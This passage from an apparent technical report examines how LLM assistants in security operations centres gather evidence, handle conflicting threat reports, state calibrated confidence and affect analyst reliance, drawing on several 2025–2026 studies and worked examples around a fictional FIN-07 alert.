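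(512 × 27) / (640 × 30) = 72%.

The result contains a useful control. FIN-07 did contact the address, so a working query had to return that machine. If the query had returned no machines, the auditor would have known it was faulty. But the control doesn't cover the three missing days in August.

With this statement, the assistant could have narrowed claim (c) to: "Office firewall logs for 27 of the last 30 days show no other machine contacting 203.0.113.45. The search did not cover 128 laptops." The analyst can check each part and see what to do next. Searching the laptops' EDR records would raise coverage to 92%. If the office machines run EDR too, the same search would fill the gap in August.

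The 72% measures coverage, not the probability that claim (c) is true. Attacks are not spread evenly over the data, and an intruder may have started on a laptop outside the office or switched off the firewall's logging. Even with full coverage, the query would miss an intruder who used a different address for each machine, so the analyst should also search for the script itself, for example by its hash.

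Software, not the model, should fill in the statement from the SIEM's own records. It should also log failed and empty queries separately, as the researchers did in their replay of the 1,247 alerts.

### The Oslo study

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested how much a model's verdict improves when the model can search for evidence. They took two half-hour sets of logs for one web server from the public AIT Log Data Set V1.1. In one half-hour, an attacker scanned the server, guessed passwords and tried to break in. The other had no attack. They invented an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour" and asked four fairly small models for a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain. Each model judged each half-hour 100 times.

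As a baseline, the models received the alert and a short overview of the network intrusion logs, with the number of events and the most frequent warnings and addresses. The researchers then put the same models into a loop:

1. The model chooses up to four prepared database queries, may add one of its own, and picks keywords for a text search of the login and system logs.
2. Ordinary software runs the searches. Each database query returns at most five rows.
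3. The model summarises the results.
4. In a separate call, the model reads the summary and gives a verdict or asks for one more round.

| Model | Attack flagged, overview only | Attack flagged, with loop | No attack: called benign, with loop | No attack: called uncertain, with loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 94% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 81% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
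| Qwen3 30B | 0% | 95% | 85% | 14% |

With the loop, the models flagged the attack in about 93% of runs on average and raised only two false alarms in 400 runs on the quiet half-hour. Without it, they never flagged the attack. According to the paper's text, all the models classified these malicious runs as benign, but in its table 66% of the verdicts are "uncertain" and 34% are "benign". The difference matters in a SOC because an uncertain alert goes to a person.

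Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* attributes the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model. But the loop also gave the models evidence that the overview lacked. In one published run, the main evidence, 286 failed logins for a single user, came from the text search. The study did not test a model given those log lines without the loop, so the extra evidence may account for much of the gain.

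The 93% comes from judging one attack many times, so it measures consistency, not how the loop would perform on other attacks. The researchers prompted the models to look for repeated login failures and scanning, both of which were present. They also chose the half-hour around the attack, so no model could search the wrong period. They call the system a proof of concept and say it needs testing on real alerts and more varied attacks.

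The quiet half-hour shows how hard it is to confirm that nothing happened. GPT-5-mini detected the attack every time but never labelled the quiet period benign, even though it requested a second round of searches in 98 of 100 runs. With five rows per query, it had little basis for ruling the period benign, so "uncertain" was a defensible answer. But a SOC that used the model would still have to investigate every false alarm by hand.

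### Filtering the logs before retrieval

Cadet and colleagues use a library of queries to decide which log data reach the prompt. Each query looks for one kind of activity, such as file downloads or connections with suspicious certificates. It groups and counts the matching events, which turns thousands of records into a short ranked list. The software indexes these lists and gives the model the seven that best match each question.

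One exercise contained 3,694 log events. A list of network alerts pointed to an infected machine by its address, a list of logins connected that address to a user, and a list of downloads showed that the machine had fetched a script from the attackers' server. No single list contained all of this evidence, but the model could combine them through the shared address.

The researchers tested the system on 129 questions from 17 malware exercises with published solutions. They measured recall as the share of items in the reference answers that the model found. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 94% and DeepSeek V3 89%, while six other models ranged from 64% to 81%.

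In the exercise with 3,694 events, the researchers also gave six of the models as many raw log entries as would fit in the prompt, which was between 0.6% and 4.3% of the log. Recall for the two best models fell from 100% to 50%. The entries that fit were the earliest, mostly harmless start-up activity, and the attackers' servers appeared only later. Adding more of one kind of log would not have been enough, because the network alerts alone contained 40% of the answers and did not identify the user.

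This design can miss activity because the model receives information only about activities for which somebody has written a query. In a separate test on an attack against a Windows network, the best models found 25 of 26 steps and missed the other because of a gap in a login filter. The researchers developed the queries for the kinds of attack they tested, so recall may be lower on unfamiliar kinds. Every malware exercise contained an infection, so the results do not show whether the system can correctly identify a clean network.

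### Code that reads the whole log

Luo, Piet and Wagner (2026), in *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs*, have the model write a program to read the log. Their system, Sieve, first extracts examples of the log's different message forms, which takes between a few seconds and about a minute. The model receives these examples, a sample of 100 lines and the analyst's question, and writes a short program that runs over the entire log in an isolated environment. If the program crashes, breaks a safety rule or returns the wrong format, the model gets the error message and up to four more attempts.

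The message forms matter because logs often record the same kind of event in several ways. One test question required finding every line that reported the address of a DHCP server, the machine that lends out network addresses. Sieve's program found all 152,000 relevant lines, while a quick text search of the kind an analyst might write under pressure found 42,000 because it covered only two types of message.

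The researchers used 133 questions about five types of log with 659,045 lines in total. They scored the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of returned rows that are right) and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Sieve averaged 0.939. On complex questions, such as which users logged in from two addresses within a minute, its average error (1 − F1) was 0.10, compared with 0.34 for scripts meant to imitate a hurried analyst. On simple questions the two were about equal, except on the DHCP logs, where Sieve did much better. The researchers wrote both the competing scripts and the reference answers, but they have published them for others to check.

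The program is useful to an auditor because it specifies the search exactly. The auditor can see which messages it matches and which period it covers. Running it again on the same log returns the same rows, whereas a model asked the same question twice may give different answers.

A program can also run without errors and return a wrong or incomplete answer. In a search for DHCP exchanges that broke the expected sequence, Sieve found only 19% of the violations, although 99.8% of the rows it returned were right. Its average F1 fell from 0.947 to 0.838 when GPT-5.4 replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a comparison that used more elaborate message examples. The programs that scored zero had all finished normally. An auditor who reruns such a program will get the same wrong answer, so the auditor also needs to test it on lines it should find.

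Sieve suits checking a precise claim such as (c), while Cadet's query library is better for an open question, such as what happened on FIN-07 that night. Sieve reads one log at a time, so checking claim (c) would require one program for the firewall log and another for the EDR records. Neither design can recover records that the company never collected.

### Reports that contradict each other

Better coverage brings in more sources, and some of them will disagree. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, studied how this affects models that work with threat reports. They tested general models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and models built for security work. One of their three main groups of failures is "contradictory knowledge", which has six types:

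| Source of the failure | General models | Security models |
|---|---|---|
| Reports disagree about an attack or what it depends on | 25.4% | 18.8% |
| Old evidence contradicts recent evidence | 17.5% | 9.7% |
| The task clashes with the model's safety training | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Sources use different names for the same thing | 5.7% | 2.0% |
| Sources store data in different structures | 4.5% | 4.5% |
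| Sources use different scoring standards | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The percentages are shares of the whole data set, and they overlap because one case can involve several failures.

To find failures, the researchers scored each answer by its similarity to a reference text and sorted the answers into bands. People checked samples from each band to decide which scores counted as failures. Four models then proposed a type for each failure in two rounds, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed or changed their answers. The resulting distribution of failure types was close to that of human labels. But a correct answer with unusual wording can get a low similarity score, so the reported rates are not accurate to the decimal places given.

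In one case, from the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange servers, some advisories said the patches fully dealt with the threat, while others warned that attackers' web shells (small programs that give remote access to a server) remained after patching. The reassuring advisories misled a Qwen-based system about how well the patches worked. The disagreement is partly about scope, since a patch can close the original hole without removing what an attacker has already installed.

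Evidence can change over time, as it did after the 2023 attacks on the file transfer program MOVEit. A model attributed the attacks to a group called Silence because of a tool associated with that group, but later evidence pointed to another group, Cl0p. The date of each report helps to settle this conflict.

Meng and colleagues tried changes at two stages. Before the model answers, the system groups passages that agree with each other and labels them by source and date. The model then has to summarise who claims what, and either choose a side with reasons or decline to answer and list the evidence that would settle the matter. For general models, the rate of failures from conflicting reports changed as follows:

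| Changes applied | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| None | 25.4% |
| Instructions to the model only | 14.6% |
| Changes to retrieval only | 6.8% |
| Both | 4.2% |

Failures from outdated evidence fell from 17.5% to 2.6% with both changes. Organising the evidence helped more than instructing the model. A model can also avoid failures by declining more questions, so a lower failure rate does not necessarily mean more useful answers.

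The researchers also propose a consistency check, which changes details that should not affect the answer, such as the victim's industry or the date, and flags the answer if it changes. This can expose a model that relies on superficial clues, but the date should affect the answer to many SOC questions. For example, if the wiki page behind claim (b) were dated 2026 instead of 2024, the assistant should be more confident about who owns the address. The researchers themselves advise dealing with outdated evidence by preferring recent reports unless they are clearly weaker.

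### Reporting a conflict or declining to answer

Some conflicts are easy to handle. PlugX and Korplug are two names for the same malware, so an assistant with a list of aliases can merge reports that use different names and say that it did so. If a newer report corrects an older one and is at least as reliable, the assistant can follow the newer report and mention the older one. A disagreement that would not change the verdict or the next step needs only a short note.

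When credible sources still disagree and the verdict depends on which is right, the assistant should present both claims with their sources and dates, and name the lookup that would decide between them. It should not choose a claim because more reports repeat it, since those reports may all have copied the same original. It also should not combine the claims into a vague sentence that neither source supports.

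The assistant should decline to give a benign verdict when a necessary search failed or left out data that could change the result. It should still tell the analyst what evidence it has found, what data is missing and which search to run next. The SOC also has to track how often the assistant declines, since an assistant that is always uncertain leaves all the work to the analysts.

On FIN-07, the assistant could not report that the old wiki page conflicted with the ticket about the provider's new addresses, because the ticket was not in the prompt. If the prompt had included both passages, then given the failed registry lookup, the assistant should have said that the owner of the address was unconfirmed, called the alert uncertain, and asked the analyst to repeat the lookup and search the EDR records.

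## What a confidence figure tells the analyst

Claim (d) is a benign verdict on the FIN-07 alert, with 95% confidence and a recommendation to close it. If the figure is a probability, it implies a 5% chance that the alert is malicious. The analyst has to decide whether to believe the 95%, and whether a 5% risk is low enough to close the alert.

### Calibration and two ways to measure it

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Of 100 verdicts given with 95% confidence, about 95 should be right. Calibration is a property of many answers, so nobody can check it on FIN-07 alone.

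ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, use two common measures. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |conf_b − acc_b|,

where n is the number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, conf_b their average stated confidence and acc_b the share that are right. The Brier score needs no bins:

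Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the stated confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For both measures, 0 is the best possible value. An assistant that always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25.

Suppose an assistant gives verdicts on ten invented alerts, five with 95% confidence and five with 50%:

| Alerts | Stated confidence | Verdict | Squared error of each | Sum |
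|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | Right | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.95 | Wrong | 0.9025 | 0.9025 |
| 3 | 0.50 | Right | 0.2500 | 0.7500 |
| 2 | 0.50 | Wrong | 0.2500 | 0.5000 |

The squared errors add up to 2.1625, so the Brier score is about 0.216. The one confident mistake accounts for more than 40% of it. For the ECE, the assistant was right on 80% of the first five alerts and 60% of the other five:

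ECE = 0.5 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.5 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.125.

If all ten alerts were in one bin, the average confidence would be 72.5% and the accuracy 70%. The ECE would fall to 0.025 because the overconfidence in one group would partly cancel the underconfidence in the other. A vendor who quotes an ECE should therefore also state the bins.

Confidence figures can score well without helping the analyst. If the assistant had attached 70% to all ten verdicts, its ECE would be 0 and its Brier score 0.21, better on both measures, but the analyst could not tell from the figures which verdicts to check first. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) adds that a model can be well calibrated and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it does. For example, an assistant might correctly report a 30% chance of error and close the alert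 anyway.

### Accuracy, consistency and wording

ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and asked for a confidence figure with every answer. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 82.7% right and had a Brier score of 0.103. A human volunteer got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105, because the volunteer's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Five of the models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing among four options and saying "25%" each time. The researchers' headline result, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, is weaker than it sounds. The best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored 0.103, and the Brier score itself partly rewards accuracy.

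People also mistake consistency for calibration. One of the five agent designs compared in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* investigated every alert three times and took the majority verdict. It missed 54.2% of the attack alerts, compared with 40.4% for a design that made a single pass. Three runs of the same model with the same tools can agree on a wrong verdict because they all overlooked the same log.

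Confident wording is even weaker evidence. In an example from the same paper, an agent examined seven successful email logins by one user within three minutes. It proposed, with a confidence of 0.95, that they were an attack, and wrote that the logins were too close together for a person at a keyboard. But a mail program that reconnects produces the same pattern, and the alert was benign. The agent's judging component then gave the correct verdict with a confidence of 0.90, lower than for the wrong one.

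### Where the number comes from

A confidence figure can come from the probabilities a language model uses to pick each fragment of text. Software can multiply the probabilities of the fragments that make up the verdict. If "benign" consists of three fragments with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.98, the product is 0.95. This is the probability that the model would write that word after that prompt, so an outdated wiki page in the prompt can raise it without making the alert any more likely to be benign. Many hosted models don't provide these probabilities.

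The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a figure, and the 95% in claim (d) probably came from this. The model generates the number the same way it generates the rest of the answer. In tests of small open models, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that stated confidence was on average 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. Stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above the confidence calculated from fragment probabilities on the same questions. Gemma-3-4B, for example, answered 15.7% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.78 for its stated confidence and 0.50 for its fragment probabilities. Larger models may do better, but these results show that two confidence figures for the same answer can differ widely.

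A third method is to ask the model the same question several times and count the answers. If 19 of 20 runs say "benign", the confidence figure is 95%, but this takes about 20 times as much compute as a single run. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) instead measures agreement across different predictors when routing support tickets, which should help if the predictors make different mistakes.

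The SOC can also use past verdicts with known outcomes to fit a curve that converts a raw confidence figure into the share of verdicts at that confidence that were right. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression uses steps that never go down. If verdicts with a stated confidence of 95% were right 80% of the time, the display shows 80%. Outcomes are hard to get because a SOC rarely learns whether an alert it closed was benign, but it can review a sample to find out. A new model or prompt may require a new curve.

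Fitting also doesn't correct a poor ranking of the answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out that a strictly increasing conversion keeps them in the same order. If the assistant gives its highest figures to its worst verdicts, the conversion will bring the figures closer to the verdicts' actual accuracy on average, but it won't help the analyst choose which verdicts to check.

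None of the raw confidence figures is safe to use untested. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) tested eight models on 14 social science measurement tasks and found them poorly calibrated whether the figures came from stated confidence, repeated runs or fragment probabilities. The provenance record should therefore include both the figure and the method that produced it.

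### The same system at a different base rate

The base rate is the share of cases that are malicious before anyone investigates them. Suppose a system catches 80% of malicious cases and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones. With 10,000 alerts, its verdicts would turn out as follows:

| | 20% malicious | 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious alerts caught | 1,600 | 80 |
| Benign alerts wrongly flagged | 400 | 495 |
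| Malicious verdicts that are right | 80% | 14% |
| Malicious alerts missed | 400 | 20 |
| Benign alerts correctly passed | 7,600 | 9,405 |
| Benign verdicts that are right | 95% | 99.8% |

In general, the share of malicious verdicts that are right is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π)),

where π is the base rate, s the share of malicious cases caught and f the share of benign cases flagged. The system is equally good in both columns, but a confidence figure fitted to past cases in the first would be badly wrong in the second. Axelsson described the problem for intrusion detection in 1999. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, is what limits such systems.

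The bottom row can be falsely reassuring. The majority-vote design sent 8.5% of the 1,247 alerts to analysts and dismissed about 1,141, including 122 attacks. A label of "89% confident" on every dismissal would have been accurate, even though the design missed more than half of the attacks.

A test with many attacks also makes malicious verdicts look more reliable than they would be in most SOCs. The same researchers' triage agent caught 218 of the 225 attack alerts and flagged 12 of the 1,022 benign ones, so about 95% of its malicious verdicts were right. If its error rates stayed the same and 1% of alerts were attacks, about 45% of those verdicts would be right. In a second test, where 5.9% of alerts were attacks, 90.5% were right, but that figure comes from only 21 flagged alerts.

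*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, reports base rates from the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. The center's network monitoring tool raised 115 million alerts between 2018 and 2022, and about 0.01% were associated with a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matched an event with a legitimate explanation.

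The base rate therefore depends on what "malicious" means. At this site, about 86% of the malicious verdicts from the system in the table would be right if the term includes failed attempts, but only about 0.16% would be right if it means successful attacks alone. The site is an open research network and the data cover only network alerts, so other SOCs need to measure their own base rates. The base rate here leaves out 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period because they could not be detected from the network alerts.

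### How sure is sure enough to close

Let p be the probability that an alert is malicious, C_miss the cost of closing a malicious alert and C_false the cost of escalating a benign one. Closing the alert has an expected cost of p · C_miss, and escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_false. Escalation is cheaper when

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

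If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a needless escalation, the threshold for escalating is a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of malice. The 95% on FIN-07 leaves a 5% chance, so the analyst should escalate even if the figure is perfectly calibrated. If a needless escalation counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is 2.5 units from closing the alert and 0.95 from escalating it. Closing would be justified only if the assistant were right at least 98% of the time when it gives such a verdict.

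The ratio of 50 is an assumption, but at 5%, escalation is cheaper whenever a miss costs more than 19 times as much as a needless escalation. The formula also assumes that tier 2 always recognises the attack. If it misses half the attacks sent to it, escalation prevents only half of the loss, and the threshold rises to 1/26, or 3.8%, which FIN-07 still exceeds.

A low threshold creates a lot of work. For alerts right at the 2% threshold, analysts examine about 50 benign ones for each attack they find. When the tier 2 queue is full, each needless escalation also delays a real case, so C_false rises and the threshold should rise with it. A miss may also do far more harm on a server that holds payroll data than on a test machine, which is a reason to set thresholds by type of machine.

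The threshold also falls where calibration is hardest to measure. If an assistant assigns 99% confidence to "benign" verdicts that are right only 95% of the time, the SOC will close alerts that carry a 5% risk. When such verdicts make up a tenth of all answers, the error adds only 0.004 to the ECE. A vendor could therefore report an excellent ECE even if confidence figures near the threshold are too high by more than the SOC can tolerate.

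*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) describes a software layer added after an existing classifier. For each network alert, the layer either passes on the classifier's label for the attack technique or defers the alert to an analyst. Someone still has to set the threshold for how much doubt is enough to defer.

### Two tests on threat reports

A 2025 audit measured the calibration of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real threat reports about attacks by 86 groups between 2008 and 2020. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, and the longest had more than 21,000. The models had to extract the attacking group, the campaign, the CVE numbers and the attack techniques. In a second task, they were given a group's name and description and had to supply facts about it, such as its country and goals.

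The researchers tested each model without examples, with a few examples in the prompt, and after fine-tuning, which is further training on sample cases. Without examples, the models found 87–90% of the CVE numbers and 72–77% of the campaigns. Examples and fine-tuning often made the results worse. GPT-4o's score for campaigns fell from 72% to 58% after fine-tuning.

To measure consistency, the researchers repeated each prompt ten times at temperature 0 with the same random seed and calculated confidence intervals for the scores. In the extraction task no interval was wider than 0.02, and in the second task the widest was 0.06. The researchers call the models inconsistent because the intervals were not zero, but variation of this size matters much less than the 10% of CVE numbers that even the best models missed. Because the intervals describe average scores, they would stay narrow even if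 each run failed on different reports. An analyst therefore can't use them to judge whether a second run on the same report would give the same answer.

The audit measured calibration only for GPT-4o, the one model of the three that revealed its fragment probabilities. For extraction, the results were:

| What GPT-4o extracted | ECE, no examples | Brier score, no examples | ECE after fine-tuning |
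|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Attacking group | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| CVE numbers | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Attack techniques | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

Fine-tuning improved calibration for CVE numbers and worsened it for every other field. Before fine-tuning, attack techniques had the best ECE but the worst Brier score, so a SOC that looked only at the ECE would have placed the most trust in the field with the largest squared errors.

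All three models are now old. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested two recent low-cost models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on the same collection of reports, with the more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol as a comparison. Their stated confidence averaged 80–90% or more, but only 5–32% of the extracted items counted as correct. The ECE of the stated confidence ranged from 0.53 to 0.94, and the expensive model did no better than the cheap ones.

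Whether a model's confidence figures are well calibrated depends on what counts as correct. The answer key lists only the main items in each campaign, while the models also extracted CVE numbers and groups that a report mentions as background. From a labelled sample of 360 items, Qian estimates that these background mentions made up 65.6% of the false positives (extracted items that counted as wrong), and that relevant items missing from the key made up another 19.9%. Only 1.2% had no support in the text. If a model gives a flaw 90% confidence, that figure may be about right for whether the report mentions the flaw but badly wrong for whether the attackers used it. These estimates rely on labels from other language models, and Qian has not yet had people check a sample.

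Agreement between five runs was much better calibrated than stated confidence. For CVE numbers, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16–0.21, compared with 0.84–0.94 for stated confidence. Agreement also helped rank answers by how likely they were to be correct. Of the group names that DeepSeek extracted, 32% were correct overall, compared with 50% of those in the most consistent 30%. But the highest-ranked answers could still be wrong. Eleven of the top 13 group names were incorrect, and an analyst who reviewed only low-scoring items would have missed those errors.

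Qian also inserted one false sentence into each report, saying that the attackers had used a vulnerability that does not exist. In 45 cases, DeepSeek accepted the sentence 95.6% of the time and GLM every time, with high stated confidence and high agreement between runs. An analyst could not have spotted the error from either measure, because both reflect the content of the report. Qian concludes that analysts can use confidence to decide which answers to review first, but not to establish whether an answer is true.

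This work confirms the earlier audit's finding that models are overconfident. The ECE values do not show that models have become worse, because the audit used fragment probabilities and a narrower scoring rule, while Qian's highest values come from stated confidence.

Models have done better in other tests. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question in *ConfidenceBench*. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 estimated how often AI agents would succeed on three cybersecurity benchmarks, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But they could use the other agents' results, and they were estimating a success rate rather than judging their own answers. Overconfidence therefore varies between models and tasks, so a SOC has to measure it on its own alerts with the model it uses.

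### Connecting the display to the costs

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose that the analyst's screen should show what a figure means for the decision. They leave the detection model alone and compare three displays:

- The basic display shows only the predicted label, which is malicious if the score is at least 0.5.
- The mismatched display shows the raw score. The simulated analyst escalates at 0.7 or above.
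- The aligned display shows a calibrated score, a low, medium or high uncertainty label, and a recommendation based on costs. With a miss costing ten times as much as a false alarm, it recommends escalation at 1/11, or about 9%.

No real analysts took part. Fixed rules made the decisions on UNSW-NB15, a public set of network traffic records. The scores came from two conventional classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest, not from a language model. The researchers calculated the total cost as ten times the misses plus the false alarms:

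| Classifier and display | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, basic | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression, mismatched | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression, aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest, basic | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest, mismatched | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest, aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

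The aligned display cut the cost by a factor of about 6 for logistic regression and 15 for the random forest, compared with the basic display. Chowdhury and Tanvir also argue that a mismatched display is worse than showing no score, but for the random forest the mismatched display had a slightly lower cost than no score.

The simulation mainly shows the value of a low threshold when missing an attack is worse than raising a false alarm. None of the displays combined raw scores with the 9% threshold, so the results cannot separate the effect of calibration from that of the threshold. The uncertainty label had no effect on the decisions. A safety rule escalates high-uncertainty alerts below the threshold, but the label applies only to scores from 0.45 to 0.55, which are all above 9%. The data contain tens of thousands of attacks. In a SOC where attacks are rare, the same threshold could produce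 many more false alarms for each attack caught, unless the SOC recalibrated the scores to its own base rate.

Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 people, 25 from a university and 15 practitioners, but have not run it because they lack resources and ethics approval. Until they do, it is unknown whether analysts would follow the recommendation.

On FIN-07, an aligned display would replace "95% confident" with "5% chance of malice; escalate above 2%". The SOC could justify the 5% only by checking past verdicts of the same kind. To support closing such alerts, it would need evidence that the risk is below 2%, so it would have to independently reinvestigate a random sample of about 150 alerts with these benign verdicts and find no attack. If the true risk were 2%, a sample of 149 would contain no attack about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁴⁹ ≈ 0.05).

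## When analysts rely on the system too much or too little

Suppose the SOC has tested the assistant and found that 95% of its benign verdicts are right. One analyst may close the FIN-07 alert after a glance, and will miss some attacks by working this way. Another may repeat every lookup by hand because an earlier answer contained an invented detail, and will save no time even though the verdict is just as accurate.

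### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, here the analyst's expectation that the assistant will help even though it could fail. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and depends on how often, and on which kinds of alert, its answers are right. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on those answers. The three don't always match. An analyst who doubts the assistant may accept its verdict because forty other alerts are waiting, and one who trusts it may check everything because the procedure requires it.

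*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes trust as calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much use it where it fails, and people who trust it too little leave a good system unused. Trust can also differ between functions of one system. The university analysts who kept the Companion's account of the evidence more often than its verdict may have been right to treat the two differently.

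*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a SOC set a trust threshold for each task to help determine how much the AI may do alone. Whether this is safe depends on what the SOC measures. A persuasive but inaccurate assistant could meet the threshold if the SOC asks analysts how much they trust it, and over-reliance would raise the score if the SOC counts how often they accept its verdicts. A threshold that gives the system more authority should therefore be based on its trustworthiness, meaning its measured accuracy at that task. Analysts' trust is worth measuring separately to see whether it matches that accuracy.

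### Two rates

A SOC can measure reliance if it knows which of the assistant's verdicts were right:

over-reliance rate = wrong verdicts the analyst accepted / wrong verdicts the analyst saw

under-reliance rate = right verdicts the analyst rejected / right verdicts the analyst saw

Knowing how often analysts agree with an assistant is not enough to calculate either rate. An analyst who accepts every verdict from an assistant that is right 95% of the time will also be right 95% of the time, with an over-reliance rate of 100%. Nobody can calculate either rate for the Companion because the study did not establish which verdicts were right.

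The rates also need to be compared with the error rates of analysts who work without the assistant. If 17% of unaided analysts think a malicious email is harmless, some analysts who accept the assistant's wrong benign verdict on it would have made the same mistake without it.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, made this comparison. The Microsoft agent he tested judges emails that employees have reported as suspicious. In normal use it closes those it considers benign, and analysts review only the rest. The trial involved 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft, who each judged 25 emails. Bono randomly assigned them to three groups:

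- The control group (52 analysts) received the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The aware group (56) received the emails with malicious verdicts first and saw each verdict with a short explanation.
- The blind group (59) received the emails in the same order as the aware group, but saw no verdicts and no mention of AI.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts found 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create mistakes to study how analysts respond to them. For a missed attack, he changed the agent's verdict on a malicious email to benign and attached the explanation from a similar harmless email. For example, an email that impersonated Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a harmless email from Microsoft 365. For a false alarm, he changed the verdict on a harmless email to malicious and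 attached the explanation from a similar malicious email.

Each analyst's 25 emails included two planted errors by the agent, one missed attack and one false alarm. The agent classified the other 23 emails correctly, four as malicious and 19 as benign. It therefore caught four of the five attacks, and it was right in four of its five malicious verdicts and 19 of its 20 benign ones. The aware group was told that malicious verdicts are about 80% correct and benign ones about 95%, which was true of their queue.

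Bono measured productivity as the number of attacks an analyst identifies per minute:

productivity = (share of reviewed emails that are malicious × share of those the analyst recognises) / average minutes per email.

Bono compared how many attacks the two groups found per minute. The aware group judged all 25 emails, but Bono counted only their work on the emails the agent had labelled malicious, to imitate normal use of the product. The control group's figure covers all emails. On the original sample, where the agent made no errors, aware analysts found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. With the planted errors and a queue in which 20% of emails were malicious, they found 3.1 times as many.

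Using the blind group's results, Bono attributes 83% of the gain to leaving out emails with benign verdicts, which analysts then did not have to read, and 17% to seeing the verdicts and explanations. The rise in overall accuracy has a similar cause. The F1 score rose by 77%, largely because precision went from 42% to 100%. When analysts see only emails with malicious verdicts, and all those verdicts are right, they cannot raise a false alarm, so precision is automatically 100%.

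For all 25 emails, the next table shows how often analysts agreed with the agent's verdict and how often the control group reached the same verdict without seeing it.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and right | 88% | 82% | 6 points, not significant |
| Benign, and right | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Malicious, but wrong | 54% | 48% | 6 points, not significant |
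| Benign, but wrong | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

The aware group's over-reliance rate was 46% for wrong benign verdicts, while 17% of control analysts made the same mistake unaided. The aware group's readiness to accept benign verdicts also helped them avoid false alarms, which they raised on 14% of the harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly, compared with 35% for the control group.

### Limits of the trial

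Bono concludes that analysts do not accept malicious verdicts uncritically. The evidence is weak, because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm. A rough calculation from the group sizes gives a 95% confidence interval from about 13 points below the control group to 25 points above it. The result is therefore compatible with no effect, but also with one almost as large as that for benign verdicts.

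Bono also points out that aware analysts spent 53% longer on malicious emails than the control group, about 2.8 minutes compared with 1.9. (The paper labels these times as seconds, but they are only plausible as minutes.) However, the aware group saw most of its malicious emails at the start of an unfamiliar task, when people tend to work slowly, while the control group saw them throughout the queue. The aware group also had an explanation to read.

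The order of the emails may also have affected the 29-point difference. In the aware group, the planted missed attack always came after the malicious verdicts, among 19 harmless emails, when attention may have dropped. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its error rate on these emails could help separate the effect of order from that of the verdicts, but the paper does not report it.

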